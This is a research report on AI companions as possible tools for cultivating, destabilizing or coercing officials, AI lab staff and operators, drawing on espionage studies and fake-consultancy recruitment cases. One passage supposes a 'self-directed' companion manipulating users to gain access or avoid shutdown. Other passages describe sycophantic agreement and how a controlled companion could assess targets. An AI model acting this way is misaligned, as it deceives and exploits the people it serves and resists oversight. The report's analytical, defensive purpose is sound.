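# AI Companions and the Psychological Targeting of People in Sensitive Positions

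## AI companions, people in sensitive positions, and who might target them

An AI companion is a conversational AI system with a lasting persona and a memory of one user, which people use for friendship, romance, advice or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. Since 2023, some intelligence veterans and security analysts have worried that whoever controls such a system could use it against users whose jobs give them access to secrets or dangerous machinery. Spies have long worked through friendship and love affairs, but software can now simulate a friendship for months with a great many people at once.

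### How a companion works

Chatbots are about sixty years old. ELIZA, released in 1966, picked keywords out of the user's sentence and returned scripted replies, which soon became repetitive (Congressional Research Service, *AI Chatbots as Companions*, 2026). Current companions use large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, to compose a new reply to each message. Standing instructions give the model a character, usually with a name and a face or voice. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) defined companion apps by their persistent characters, open-ended dialogue and AI-generated replies. They counted 489 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that offered such characters mainly or partly for social and romantic company.

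A language model does not ordinarily retain a conversation once it ends, so the app separately stores past chats, or notes drawn from them, and feeds the relevant ones back to the model next time. This makes the companion seem like a friend who remembers last week's quarrel with the boss. It also means that anyone who can open the database has a file on the user in the user's own words.

The companion is also available at any hour and tends to agree with the user. Developers commonly tune models by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. The resulting tendency to agree with and flatter users is called sycophancy. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University study from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% of those surveyed said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

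Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend on how companionship is defined. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The Elon survey, conducted in May 2026, found a share of 27% among adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot for personal advice or amusement. Only 19% of that group had named their chatbot, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

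The broad group still matters for security because its members confide in chatbots. In the Elon survey, 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, and 26% had used one to talk about problems in their work relationships. Only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private, so at least some people confided without that trust. Most used general assistants, with 83% having used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% Character.AI, so a workplace rule that covered only "companion apps" would miss most of these conversations.

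Adults have this habit as well as teenagers. More than a third of internet users aged 30 to 49 fell into the Elon group, as did about three in ten of those with a degree. Neither survey gives separate figures for people with security clearances, but there is little reason to expect them to be an exception. Abroad, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported up to 90 million visits a month to companion platforms from the UK alone.

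### Who is worth targeting

Security staff use the word "insider" for a person with authorized access whose actions, intentional or not, could harm the organization that granted it. Officials, AI laboratory staff and operators are the insiders of particular concern here.

Officials know negotiating positions, military plans and the names of colleagues, and some make decisions that a foreign government would like to influence. Foreign intelligence services already target them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* that US authorities seized websites allegedly linked to China in June 2026. Prosecutors said that fake consulting companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information.

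States now want the knowledge that AI laboratory staff hold. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article for the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) listed what intelligence services should seek, including the performance of the most advanced models, their security, new sources of training data and incidents in which developers lose control of a system. Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (someone who finds, recruits and directs human sources). He observed that many potential sources are conflicted about their AI work. In his view, money and the other classic motives still apply, but to some of these people national rivalry seems trivial compared with the existential risk from AI. His advice was for American officers approaching foreigners, but foreign officers could use it too.

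AI laboratories are acting as if they are targets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider says that large technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. The threat can also come from insiders. After an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

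Operators run weapon, power, laboratory or computing systems in which one wrong action can do serious harm. Their knowledge of alarms and shift patterns has some value to an enemy, but their control of the system has more. Even a loyal operator can be exploited to misuse that control if they are confused, exhausted or frightened at the wrong moment. The groups overlap. For example, an engineer who runs a laboratory's computing cluster belongs to two of them.

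### Cultivation, destabilization and coercion

Cultivation means building a relationship with a target over time so that the target later discloses information or takes some action. Suppose a trade official tells an AI companion about each working day and, after some months, describes a negotiating position the government has not announced. Nobody has threatened the official, who may not notice the disclosure.

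Destabilization damages a person's judgment, relationships or mental health until that person can no longer do the job safely. For example, a control-room operator might stay up night after night talking to a chatbot that endorses his suspicion of his colleagues, then start ignoring their warnings on shift. This can happen with no enemy involved, which makes a deliberate case hard to recognize.

Coercion means forcing someone to comply by threatening them, usually with exposure. For example, someone could get hold of an engineer's sexual conversations with an AI companion and threaten to send them to her family unless she hands over a document. The coercer needs only a record of the conversations, so this can happen even if the companion did nothing wrong.

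### Four arrangements

Which of these harms are possible depends on the companion's controller, meaning whoever can decide what it says or read what its user tells it. Four arrangements differ in who the controller is and in what the user is mistaken about.

| Arrangement | Controller | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile app | A state that owns the app or can give its owner orders | That the companion is an ordinary commercial product |
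| Exposed logs | An honest developer, joined by whoever steals, buys or legally demands the records | That the conversation stays between the user and the app |
| Disguised persona | The spy service or criminal group running the AI behind an account | That there is a human being on the other end |
| Self-directed model | The developer in name, though nobody has ordered the manipulation | That the system is serving the user |

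A hostile party gains the most by controlling the app itself, because it can then both read conversations and steer them. The usual example is Talkie, a companion app from the Shanghai company MiniMax. In SpyCast's *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026), Chip Usher, who spent 32 years in the CIA, said Talkie had about 11 million American users. He noted that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the security services, and he suspected that this could include back doors into particular users' conversations. Talkie's ownership and the legal requirement are established. Usher fears that someone has used the app to approach an insider, but he gave no example.

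The evidence is much better for exposed logs. An independent researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of one chatbot app, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. In August 2025, security researchers found an unprotected server streaming intimate chats in real time from two companion apps that more than 400,000 people had used, as teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images* reported. Such carelessness is not limited to a few firms. When Brigham and colleagues examined 30 companion apps, they found privacy policies for 27, and 19 of those policies provided for collecting users' conversations. Three apps disclosed that they did not encrypt data, and one rewarded users for supplying personal details, including their occupation. A thief who holds such records can profile or blackmail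 the user but cannot talk to her through the companion, so stolen logs are far more useful for coercion than for cultivation.

A user approached by a disguised persona does not know that an AI is involved. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, had 22 people converse with a human partner and an AI partner who followed the same instructions. The AI earned significantly higher trust and drew 70% to 80% of the participants' messages. When told afterwards that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. The sample was small, and earning a stranger's trust in an experiment does not show that an AI could obtain a secret, but the AI was skilled enough at building trust to suit the opening stages of such an approach.

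Whether a state has built such personas to use on officials is disputed. Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* is an archive of papers about GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The researchers interpret the papers as showing that the company collects personal data and runs AI-driven propaganda. The papers describe synthetic personas, as well as profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), which could not verify them. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools. The Vanderbilt researchers included the denial in their New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted.

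The self-directed model is the most speculative of the four. Such a model manipulates its user for ends that neither the user nor the developer chose, perhaps to gain access or to avoid being shut down. Usher said developers were well aware of the possibility and were working on guardrails against it. It belongs on the list because a user would still be exposed to it even if the companion were domestically owned, properly encrypted and honestly run.

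### From the "chatbot honeypot" to the think tanks

*Chatbot Honeypot* (Campbell, 2023), an opinion article by an intelligence analyst, brought the security argument to a general readership in Scientific American in July 2023. In espionage, a honeypot is a lure that uses romance or sex. Campbell discussed Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman accused of leaking classified documents to friends in an online chat, and noted that some of the friends in such chats were now machines. Her main concern was the unwitting leaker, who turns to a chatbot for company and lets sensitive details slip. She argued that people with clearances might be especially drawn to companions because they may not discuss their work, or the toll it takes, with anyone at home. The transcripts would then sit on a developer's servers, along with material fit for blackmail. She saw no sign that the popular apps were exploitative,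 but thought a malicious one could easily hide among the many imitators.

Later writers moved from leaks to recruitment. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race* predicted that by 2030 the most effective intelligence operations would run through companions. A Cold War case officer could handle perhaps five agents, whereas a companion could watch millions of users and choose the day when one of them was bitter about a missed promotion. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* focused more on propaganda, and described a hypothetical Russian companion that gave emotional support while gently recasting the war in Ukraine. A RAND report treated chatbot-related delusions as a security problem.

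In 2026, concern about AI companions led the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, to call for a ban on companions from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to NewsUSA's *What AI Companions Mean for National Security*. The think tank's earlier "Digital Case Officer" paper had outlined how Western services might use AI to recruit spies. It also wanted the United States to explore companions for its own intelligence gathering, as did ChinaTalk. By May, a lawyer with 27 years of clearance cases had used ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026) to warn clients about disclosure and foreign influence.

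*China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), published in July by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reported that new Chinese rules named national security as an aim and required companies to curb emotional dependence, but covered only services inside China. The Chinese government, which has large intelligence services, evidently thinks companions can influence people, but the rules are not evidence of what those services do with the technology.

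### Whether it has happened

A news search in December 2026 found no public case of an autonomous AI companion recruiting an insider. In the nearest cases, people ran the approaches. The fake consulting firms that DiMolfetta described were a familiar kind of deception, with money as the inducement. AI played a part in a similar approach described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Accounts that probably originated in China used the company's models to write emails inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, according to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

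The lack of public cases may mean that such targeting has gone undetected or that it is rare. Espionage often becomes public only with an arrest, years after the first approach, and a target who has dealt only with an app may never learn that there was anything to report. But an intelligence service has little need for an AI companion if it can get what it wants with a consulting fee and a plausible website.

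## What espionage records show about how people are recruited

Recruiters use many inducements besides consulting fees. An AI companion can offer some of them, such as friendship and flattery, so it matters how often these have led people to spy. The best public evidence is on Americans caught spying. It ends in 2015, before companion apps were common, so it covers only human recruiters.

### How 209 Americans came to spy

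*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who spied or committed closely related offenses. Herbig wrote it for a research center founded in 1986, after the US Defense Department learned that a Navy radioman, John Walker, had been spying for 20 years. The center's coders built its database from newspaper stories, biographies and other published accounts. Courts had convicted most of the 209, but the database also includes people who defected, died before trial or bargained for a lesser charge, if the evidence of espionage was clear.

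Herbig grouped the spies by when they began spying rather than when they were caught. Of these, 68 began between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 between 1990 and 2015. About 95% of the first two groups committed classic espionage, which means passing protected national security information to a foreign government or trying to. The share fell to 78% in the last group because the authorities were increasingly treating leaks, illegal exports, theft of trade secrets and unregistered work for foreign governments as espionage too.

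| How they began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Share of recruits brought in by a foreign intelligence service | 79% | 56% | 59% |
| Share of recruits brought in by a friend | 15% | 33% | 30% |
| Share of recruits brought in by family | 6% | 11% | 11% |

The last three rows are based on very few people. Since 1990, foreign services had recruited 16 of these spies, friends eight and relatives three, so a single case changes the percentages by almost four points. The 16 recruited by foreign services make up only about a quarter of the 66 recent spies whose route into espionage Herbig could establish. The rest volunteered or were recruited by friends or relatives.

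Recruits may make up a larger share of spies than the records show, because volunteers are probably easier to catch. Volunteers most often start by contacting a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies most likely to be interested. Recruits avoid that danger when their case officer arranges secure contact from the start.

Some volunteers have also been encouraged to spy. *Poking the Bear*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, describes the CIA's third video appealing to Russians disillusioned with their government. A Russian who responded would count as a volunteer, even though the CIA had helped persuade them.

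### Motives, and how to count them

The database records every motive the coders found for each person and marks one as the strongest. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give each motive's share of all the motives recorded in a period, so one spy may account for several. The last column is a count of people, not motives.

| Motive | Share of motives, 1947–1979 | Share of motives, 1980–1989 | Share of motives, 1990–2015 | Share of people with this as strongest motive, 1990–2015 |
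|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 6% | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| Recognition or ego | 2% | 5% | 13% | 1% |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0% |

Money was the most common main motive in every period, most clearly in the 1980s, when it was the strongest motive for 63% of the spies. A 1988 House Intelligence Committee report also named financial gain, rather than ideology, as the main motive of most recently caught spies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fails to Screen for Those Who Spy for Money, Report Says*. After 1990, money was followed closely by divided loyalties, Herbig's term for putting a commitment to another country or cause before the United States.

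Ingratiation means trying to win or keep the favor of a spouse, a lover, a friend or the officer running the operation. Donald Keyser, for example, passed information to his lover, who worked for a foreign intelligence service, to help with her graduate research. Recognition includes both ambition at work and the private satisfaction of acting as an expert or adviser to someone the spy admires.

A companion that praises its user and asks for his opinion appeals to both of these desires, which have become more common motives for spying. Ingratiation played some part for 22 of the 67 most recent spies, or a third, compared with six of the 68 earliest. Recognition played some part for 18, up from two. But the number for whom ingratiation was the strongest motive rose only from five to seven and then stayed there, and recognition was the strongest motive for just one recent spy. Most people who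 spied partly to please someone also had a stronger motive.

Part of the growth may also come from how the cases were recorded. The coders found about 1.5 motives per person in the earliest group and 2 in the latest. Ingratiation and recognition usually appear as secondary motives, so if newer cases have fuller press coverage, these two will make up a larger share even if spies have not changed. The wider range of offenses also matters. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, enjoyed helping journalists as an expert source and ended up giving them the names of CIA officers. His case was a leak to the press, so it shows little about how a foreign service would recruit.

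Coercion played a part for seven people in the first group and two in each of the others. Herbig attributes the drop to the loss of two common threats: Communist governments could no longer punish relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain, and being exposed as gay became less frightening as American attitudes changed.

These categories may also understate the bond that forms once spying has begun. A spy is in danger and can discuss it with almost nobody except his handler, the officer who directs him. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for 15 years, became distressed whenever contact lapsed. "I hate silence," he wrote in a letter he left at a drop site in March 2000, and he begged his "dear friends" at least to say goodbye. Evidently a strong attachment can survive on written messages, which are all that many AI companions provide.

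Spies can pass on information from memory without stealing a document. Such information made up 14% of the known forms of material passed since 1990, compared with 5% in the earliest period. An AI companion could collect it through ordinary conversation. It would have more trouble collecting other material, because in-person meetings accounted for 57% of the known methods of handing material over since 1990.

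### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence case officers recruit people through a cycle of steps and seldom begin by asking a stranger to spy. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal, sets out the cycle in six steps. An "agent" here is the recruited source, not a CIA employee.

The officer first spots people who might have the information the service wants. The officer then assesses them, checking what they have access to and starting to learn what motivates them. During development, the officer builds a relationship with the person and finds out whether they would respond to a request. The officer recruits the person as an agent only after this, and then trains and directs them. Finally, the officer either hands the agent to a colleague or breaks off contact.

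SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) has a chapter on applying AI to this cycle. Companions suit some steps much better than others. Someone who controls a companion and can read months of a user's confidences has most of what an assessment requires, and development resembles what a companion normally does to keep a relationship going.

The recruitment itself is much harder to automate. An app posing as a commercial product would reveal its purpose if it asked a user to betray his country, and a frightened user could report it with a screenshot. The app's controller would do better to skip that step and either keep listening or send a human officer who already knows what the target cares about. Both possibilities are inferences from the recruitment cycle, and no public case demonstrates either.

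### MICE and Burkett's alternative

CIA officers have traditionally explained why people spy with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Some versions replace ego with excitement, and some add a G for grievance. Burkett thought the list encouraged officers to look for weaknesses and use them to control people. Treating a committed agent as if he cared only about money can make him feel like hired help. An agent who spies under threat tends to be angry and do just enough to avoid punishment, so CIA training discourages coercion. The agency's wartime predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services, warned its officers in capital letters not to try to buy people.

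His main example is Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. Ames was close to bankruptcy and planned a single exchange of information for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him, then told him that Moscow's only concern was his safety and that to protect him, the Soviets needed to know who might expose him. Ames wrote down the names of almost every CIA agent in the Soviet Union. He had come for money, but Cherkashin got the list by showing concern for his safety. This account comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and he had good reason to exaggerate his own skill.

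Burkett wanted officers to learn six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People tend to return favors (reciprocation) and comply with those who seem to be in charge (authority). They value what is hard to get (scarcity) and like to act in line with what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency). They are easier to persuade if they like the person asking (liking) or believe others have done the same (social proof). Liking matters throughout the recruitment cycle. The officer hopes to become, in Burkett's words, "perhaps the ONLY person" who truly understands the agent.

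Many users already feel that way about their companions without any effort by an officer. Some of the other principles apply to companions better than others. A companion can do small favors all day, and its memory lets it remind a user of what he said last month. But it has less authority than an officer who visibly represents a powerful government, and it can't easily use scarcity because it is always available.

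It is uncertain how much the principles explain about espionage. Burkett argued from experience and individual cases rather than from data on agents. Cialdini tested his principles in experiments, but people in such studies face only small requests. In one story that Burkett borrows, Cialdini turns down a ticket to a Boy Scout circus and then finds himself buying two chocolate bars. Someone who hands over classified documents, by contrast, could face life in prison. Herbig, who also discusses the principles, likewise notes that a favor may automatically prompt some helpful response, but that this response could be a harmless favor in return.

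### How imprisoned spies saw themselves

Project Slammer was a US intelligence study in which researchers interviewed convicted spies, assessed them psychologically and spoke to people who knew them. Its early findings are in the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), which has since been declassified.

When they began to spy, these men saw themselves as special and deserving, and as stuck in an unsatisfactory situation. They did not think they were bad people or traitors. As their problems mounted, their choices seemed to narrow until espionage looked reasonable. Many regarded it as a victimless crime and thought that if the information were important, someone would have protected it better. They felt no remorse until after their arrest, and even then they thought mainly of their own stress and the pain they had caused their families.

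Almost none of the spies interviewed had taken their jobs intending to spy. The idea came once they were in positions of trust, so a check at hiring could not have found it. The interviews also suggest that spying gets lonely. Some of the men grew tired of it and considered confessing, but thought that even asking how would risk punishment. They often told a wife, lover or friend what they were doing, and some drew associates into it.

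People with such a secret might now tell a chatbot instead. A sycophantic companion could agree that the user's employer had treated him badly and that he had few options left, which would reinforce the reasoning that the imprisoned spies described. A better one might point out that he still had choices, such as talking to a lawyer.

The Slammer report is a weak basis for estimating how common any of this is. It covers only men, most of them volunteers, and does not give the number interviewed. Prisoners also have reasons to describe their crimes as understandable. The report is mainly useful for showing how a spy can justify himself without feeling like an enemy of his country.

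In *Why Spy Now?*, Wilder (2017) argued that three things come together before a person spies: a vulnerable personality, a life crisis and an opportunity. The internet has changed opportunity most, by making it far easier to find someone who wants secrets, but it can also worsen the other two. Wilder argued that online groups can validate an extreme view or a desire for revenge, and that people who struggle to separate fantasy from reality may find actions taken on a screen less real.

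Wilder also wrote that unscrupulous intelligence services have created crises to make a target easier to recruit, for instance by running up his gambling debts or involving him in a risky affair with a partner they control. An AI companion is another kind of partner such a service could control. But Wilder added that people in trouble can also find help on the internet, if they meet someone who eases their loneliness and steers them toward legal solutions. Companions could also help in this way.

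### The critical path

Insider threat researchers have tried to combine personality, crisis and circumstance into a single sequence. The best-known attempt is the critical path, which Shaw and Sellers (2015) described in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal. They applied it to espionage, workplace violence, sabotage and leaks. In their model, risk builds through four kinds of factor, roughly in order, before the hostile act.

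The path starts with predispositions that someone brings to the job. These include medical or psychiatric conditions that affect judgment, difficult personality traits, a history of breaking rules, risky contacts and unusual travel. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies in which 20 had problems with alcohol. Eleven were heavy drinkers, seven had convictions for drunk driving and 16 had a family history of alcoholism. But nine said their drinking had increased while they were spying, so drinking was sometimes a result of espionage as well as a possible cause.

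Stressors then put pressure on these weaknesses. They can be personal, professional or financial, and even a welcome change such as a promotion can be a stressor if the person struggles to adjust. Shaw and Sellers report that 78% of insiders in one study had suffered at least one negative event at work before they communicated with a foreign government, and 92% had by the time they passed it controlled or classified information. Some stress came from outside work, as it did for Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the Army. He did most of his spying during the three years in which his wife was dying of cancer, soon after the sudden death of his mother.

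The next sign is concerning behavior that colleagues or managers can observe, such as quarrels, security violations, unexplained absences or unreported foreign travel. In a study of insiders who attacked their organizations' computer systems, 80% had already drawn their employers' attention with such behavior. The missed warnings about Ames and Ana Montes, a defense analyst who spied for Cuba, suggest that the signs are much easier to recognize afterward.

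The last factor is a problematic response from the organization. Managers may do nothing because they do not know what is happening, or because privacy rules and poor communication prevent people from combining what they know. Managers can also act too harshly. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked its systems. After he was caught, he said he did it because security staff had humiliated him.

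Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees show every factor, and that good management or other help can take someone off the path before harm is done. They also note that intelligence officers could use the model to judge whether a foreigner might be open to recruitment. Information about an employee's private troubles is therefore useful both to people trying to help him and to people trying to recruit him, and an AI companion's logs might describe those troubles in more detail than a personnel file.

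The stress in the model also appears in the data on crises in Herbig's appendix. She drew on work that describes two stages. First, a problem such as a divorce builds over several months, and the person may think about spying without doing it. Then one more event, perhaps another lawyer's bill, triggers the decision.

Money problems were the most common background trouble. A third of the 209 spies reportedly had difficulty with debt in the six months before they began spying, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have been the trigger for 16 of them. A personal or workplace conflict was the trigger for another 16. Family trouble was also common. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had begun an affair and 19 had separated or divorced. Some people fall into several of these groups. The counts are minimums because the published accounts of many cases contain no information on these problems.

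A person in such a crisis might well tell a companion first. People who would hide a debt or an affair from a spouse could discuss it at length with software. The two-stage account suggests that the months before the trigger matter most, because the person is still undecided. A hostile controller with access to those conversations would learn of the trouble well before a security office that relied on court records and credit reports.

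### What the evidence cannot show

All of these studies draw on people who were caught. A spy who drank heavily, bought a Jaguar and quarreled with his boss was more likely to attract attention than one who lived quietly. The studies may therefore describe careless spies better than successful ones. Out of loyalty to Israel, Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer, let an Israeli consular official photograph classified documents in his basement for six years. The FBI did not arrest him until 2008, 18 years after he retired.

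It is hard to establish a spy's motives, even after the spy is caught. Herbig's coders inferred motives from published accounts, and she called their ranking of those motives subjective. Caught spies also tend to describe their motives favorably. Several told the courts that they had only wanted to help another country, which may have been true but also sounded better than saying they had wanted the money.

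A more serious problem is the lack of comparison groups. A bad performance review, a stressful office or trouble with a colleague would each be enough to count towards the 92% figure for negative events at work, and many loyal employees could report the same over a similar period. The increase from 78% to 92% is not surprising, because the second figure covers a longer time, during which more could go wrong. The 92% figure also comes from an unpublished manuscript, so readers cannot easily check how its author defined the events. Herbig reports that a third of the spies had trouble with debt, but gives no rate for colleagues with the same access who never spied.

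Most people with these traits and troubles never betray anyone. About one American in ten has a personality disorder, which would mean roughly 10,000 people in a workforce of 100,000. That workforce might include a handful of spies. Even if every spy had such a disorder, having one would be very weak evidence that an employee was a spy. The same is true of being lonely, going through a divorce or being attached to an AI companion.

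The developers of the critical path, including Shaw, have since acknowledged that nobody has fully validated it against groups of known offenders and innocent employees. Because insider acts are so rare, they expect even a good test to wrongly flag some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. They also do not know how long the effects of stress last or whether risk builds steadily. Their scoring mostly adds up the factors, although some combinations may be much more dangerous than their total score indicates. The model could entirely miss a person who shows few signs.

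In a pilot study by the method's developers, employees known to be trustworthy had an average risk score of 14.8, compared with 27.0 for those referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. The groups rank as expected, but the differences may partly reflect how much was known about each group, since investigators search a caught spy's past for debts and quarrels far more thoroughly than anyone examines a trusted colleague's. A fairer test would score people before anyone knew the outcome, then see who offended. The developers say they need such studies. They also disclose that their company earns money from training people to use the method.

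For now, the critical path is more useful for deciding who may need help than for predicting who will spy. Offering debt counseling to an employee who was never going to sell secrets does little harm, but accusing that employee could do a great deal.

### Where a companion would fit

An AI companion is good at giving people attention, praise and a sense of being understood. These correspond most closely to ingratiation and recognition, the two motives whose shares grew most. But one or the other was the strongest motive for only eight of the 67 recent spies. If future cases resemble these, a companion would be more useful for strengthening another motive than for turning a contented employee into a spy.

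A companion could also exploit disgruntlement, the strongest motive for 15% of the recent group, by agreeing with every complaint. It is less certain that one could create divided loyalties. A companion might gradually change how its user saw a foreign country, but many of the spies in Herbig's data already had relatives, business contacts or cultural ties abroad. A companion would be least useful for recruiting people motivated by money. Its controller could pay someone but would still have to move the money without being noticed, and the companion would add little to a plain offer of cash.

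A large share of spies volunteer, which further limits the threat from AI companions. Someone who has already decided to sell secrets mainly needs a buyer, so removing every hostile companion from the market would not stop most volunteers. A companion could still influence people earlier, while they brood over a grievance but before they decide to spy, though no study has measured whether it would.

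Friends and relatives recruited 11 of the 27 recent recruits. They already had the target's trust, which foreign officers usually have to build from nothing. An AI companion can also gain a person's trust before any intelligence service is involved, and a hostile state that later gains control of the companion could use that trust.

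## Finding and profiling people with access

A recruiter has to find people before trying to win their trust. Case officers once did this stage of the recruitment cycle, known as spotting and assessing, mostly in person. Much of it now happens on job sites, where targets identify themselves by answering an advertisement.

### The fake consulting firms

On June 10, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 internet domains, most of them in the names of consulting firms. According to the FBI's affidavit supporting the seizure, the people behind the sites began creating them in November 2023. They advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on Upwork, Wellfound and other hiring platforms. The advertisements openly sought current or former US government and military employees to advise unnamed clients.

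The firms were mostly fake. The operators invented some staff, stole the identities of others, and used AI-generated photographs. They took other headshots from real companies and people without their knowledge, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) noted in *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026). One site carried testimonials from characters in the film comedy *Anchorman*, Lybrand reported in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*.

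People who got the jobs wrote papers on subjects such as Iran, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US relations with China. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the work look like ordinary freelancing. The recruiters used Telegram and other encrypted apps, and pressed for "exclusive" or "insider" information. They paid through PayPal from foreign cards and accounts, some in the names of people who did not exist, and used cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from.

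The affidavit describes seven recruits without naming them, and Lybrand found it unclear whether any classified material was passed on. The FBI believes the operators, all of them overseas, were working for the Chinese government "wittingly or unwittingly". The operators denied that any foreign government was involved, and no trial has tested the seizure affidavit's allegations. The public accounts mention AI only as a source of photographs, videos and other content for the deception, with no suggestion that a language model chose the targets or talked to them.

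A week before the seizures, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint bulletin attributing such schemes to China's military intelligence services. China has repeatedly called such accusations "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

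According to the bulletin in the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, the recruiters rank résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Any interviews are held online, and the recruiters may ask about government contacts or, with military applicants, a unit's activities and home base. The successful candidate writes a trial report on a broad topic such as international trade. The client then asks for more privileged information, at a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report.

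A job advertisement solves much of a recruiter's spotting problem. An officer at a reception has to guess who matters and who might be open to an offer, whereas an applicant supplies a career history and has already shown an interest in earning money. Some applicants also reveal that they are under strain. Nextgov's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes foreign recruiters taking advantage of the federal layoffs. Lybrand cites a Naval Criminal Investigative Service report alleging that a foreign intelligence officer told an asset to pursue federal employees who had marked themselves "open to work" on LinkedIn, a label that can indicate what the critical path calls a stressor.

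The recruiters are also interested in people with only indirect access, including academics, journalists and think tank staff. Two supposed consultancies approached reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) after it published an investigation of Chinese repression abroad. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes how a contact calling himself "William Harrison" offered $300 an article, then messaged on WhatsApp from a Hong Kong number under a different, Chinese name. The other contact sent a link resembling those that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal files. An approach that looks like recruitment may therefore be an attempt to break into the target's accounts.

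Seizing the websites probably did not disrupt the method for long. FDD points out that Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, was already using front companies on LinkedIn to recruit sources a decade ago. After US authorities seized a Russian influence operation's fake news sites in 2024, the operators had them running again within 24 hours.

### How many people are approached

Britain has published the clearest counts. McCallum (2021) said in *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites. Two years later, MI5 put the number of people contacted at more than 20,000, according to TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets*. The two figures do not give an exact rate of growth because the first counts approaches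 and the second counts people. In November 2025, MI5 warned members of Parliament that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn profiles for outreach "at scale", according to Hui (2025) in *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*.

Australia's figures are less precise. In *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024*, Burgess (2024), the head of ASIO, the country's security service, said that disguised spies had sent friend requests to "thousands" of Australians and could send hundreds of such requests a day. He also counted 14,000 Australians on one networking site who advertised a security clearance or intelligence work. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) later reported more than 35,000 profiles on one site that indicated access to sensitive information. About 400 mentioned work on AUKUS, the defense pact with Britain and the United States. The later count uses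 a broader definition, so it does not show that Australians became less careful. Both counts include people a spy could find, whether or not one contacted them.

None of these counts measures how many people replied or gave anything away. Burgess described one target, whom he called Ian, replying to "Sophy" from a fictional company called Data 31 and asking what the job paid. ASIO stepped in before he disclosed any secrets. According to The Strategist's *Five Eyes, ASIO warnings are not separate. Nor should our response be*, ASIO stopped another fake consultant, who was after AUKUS information, by borrowing the target's phone and calling the spy. But the team behind "Sophy" had earlier recruited a former Australian politician, so the method sometimes works.

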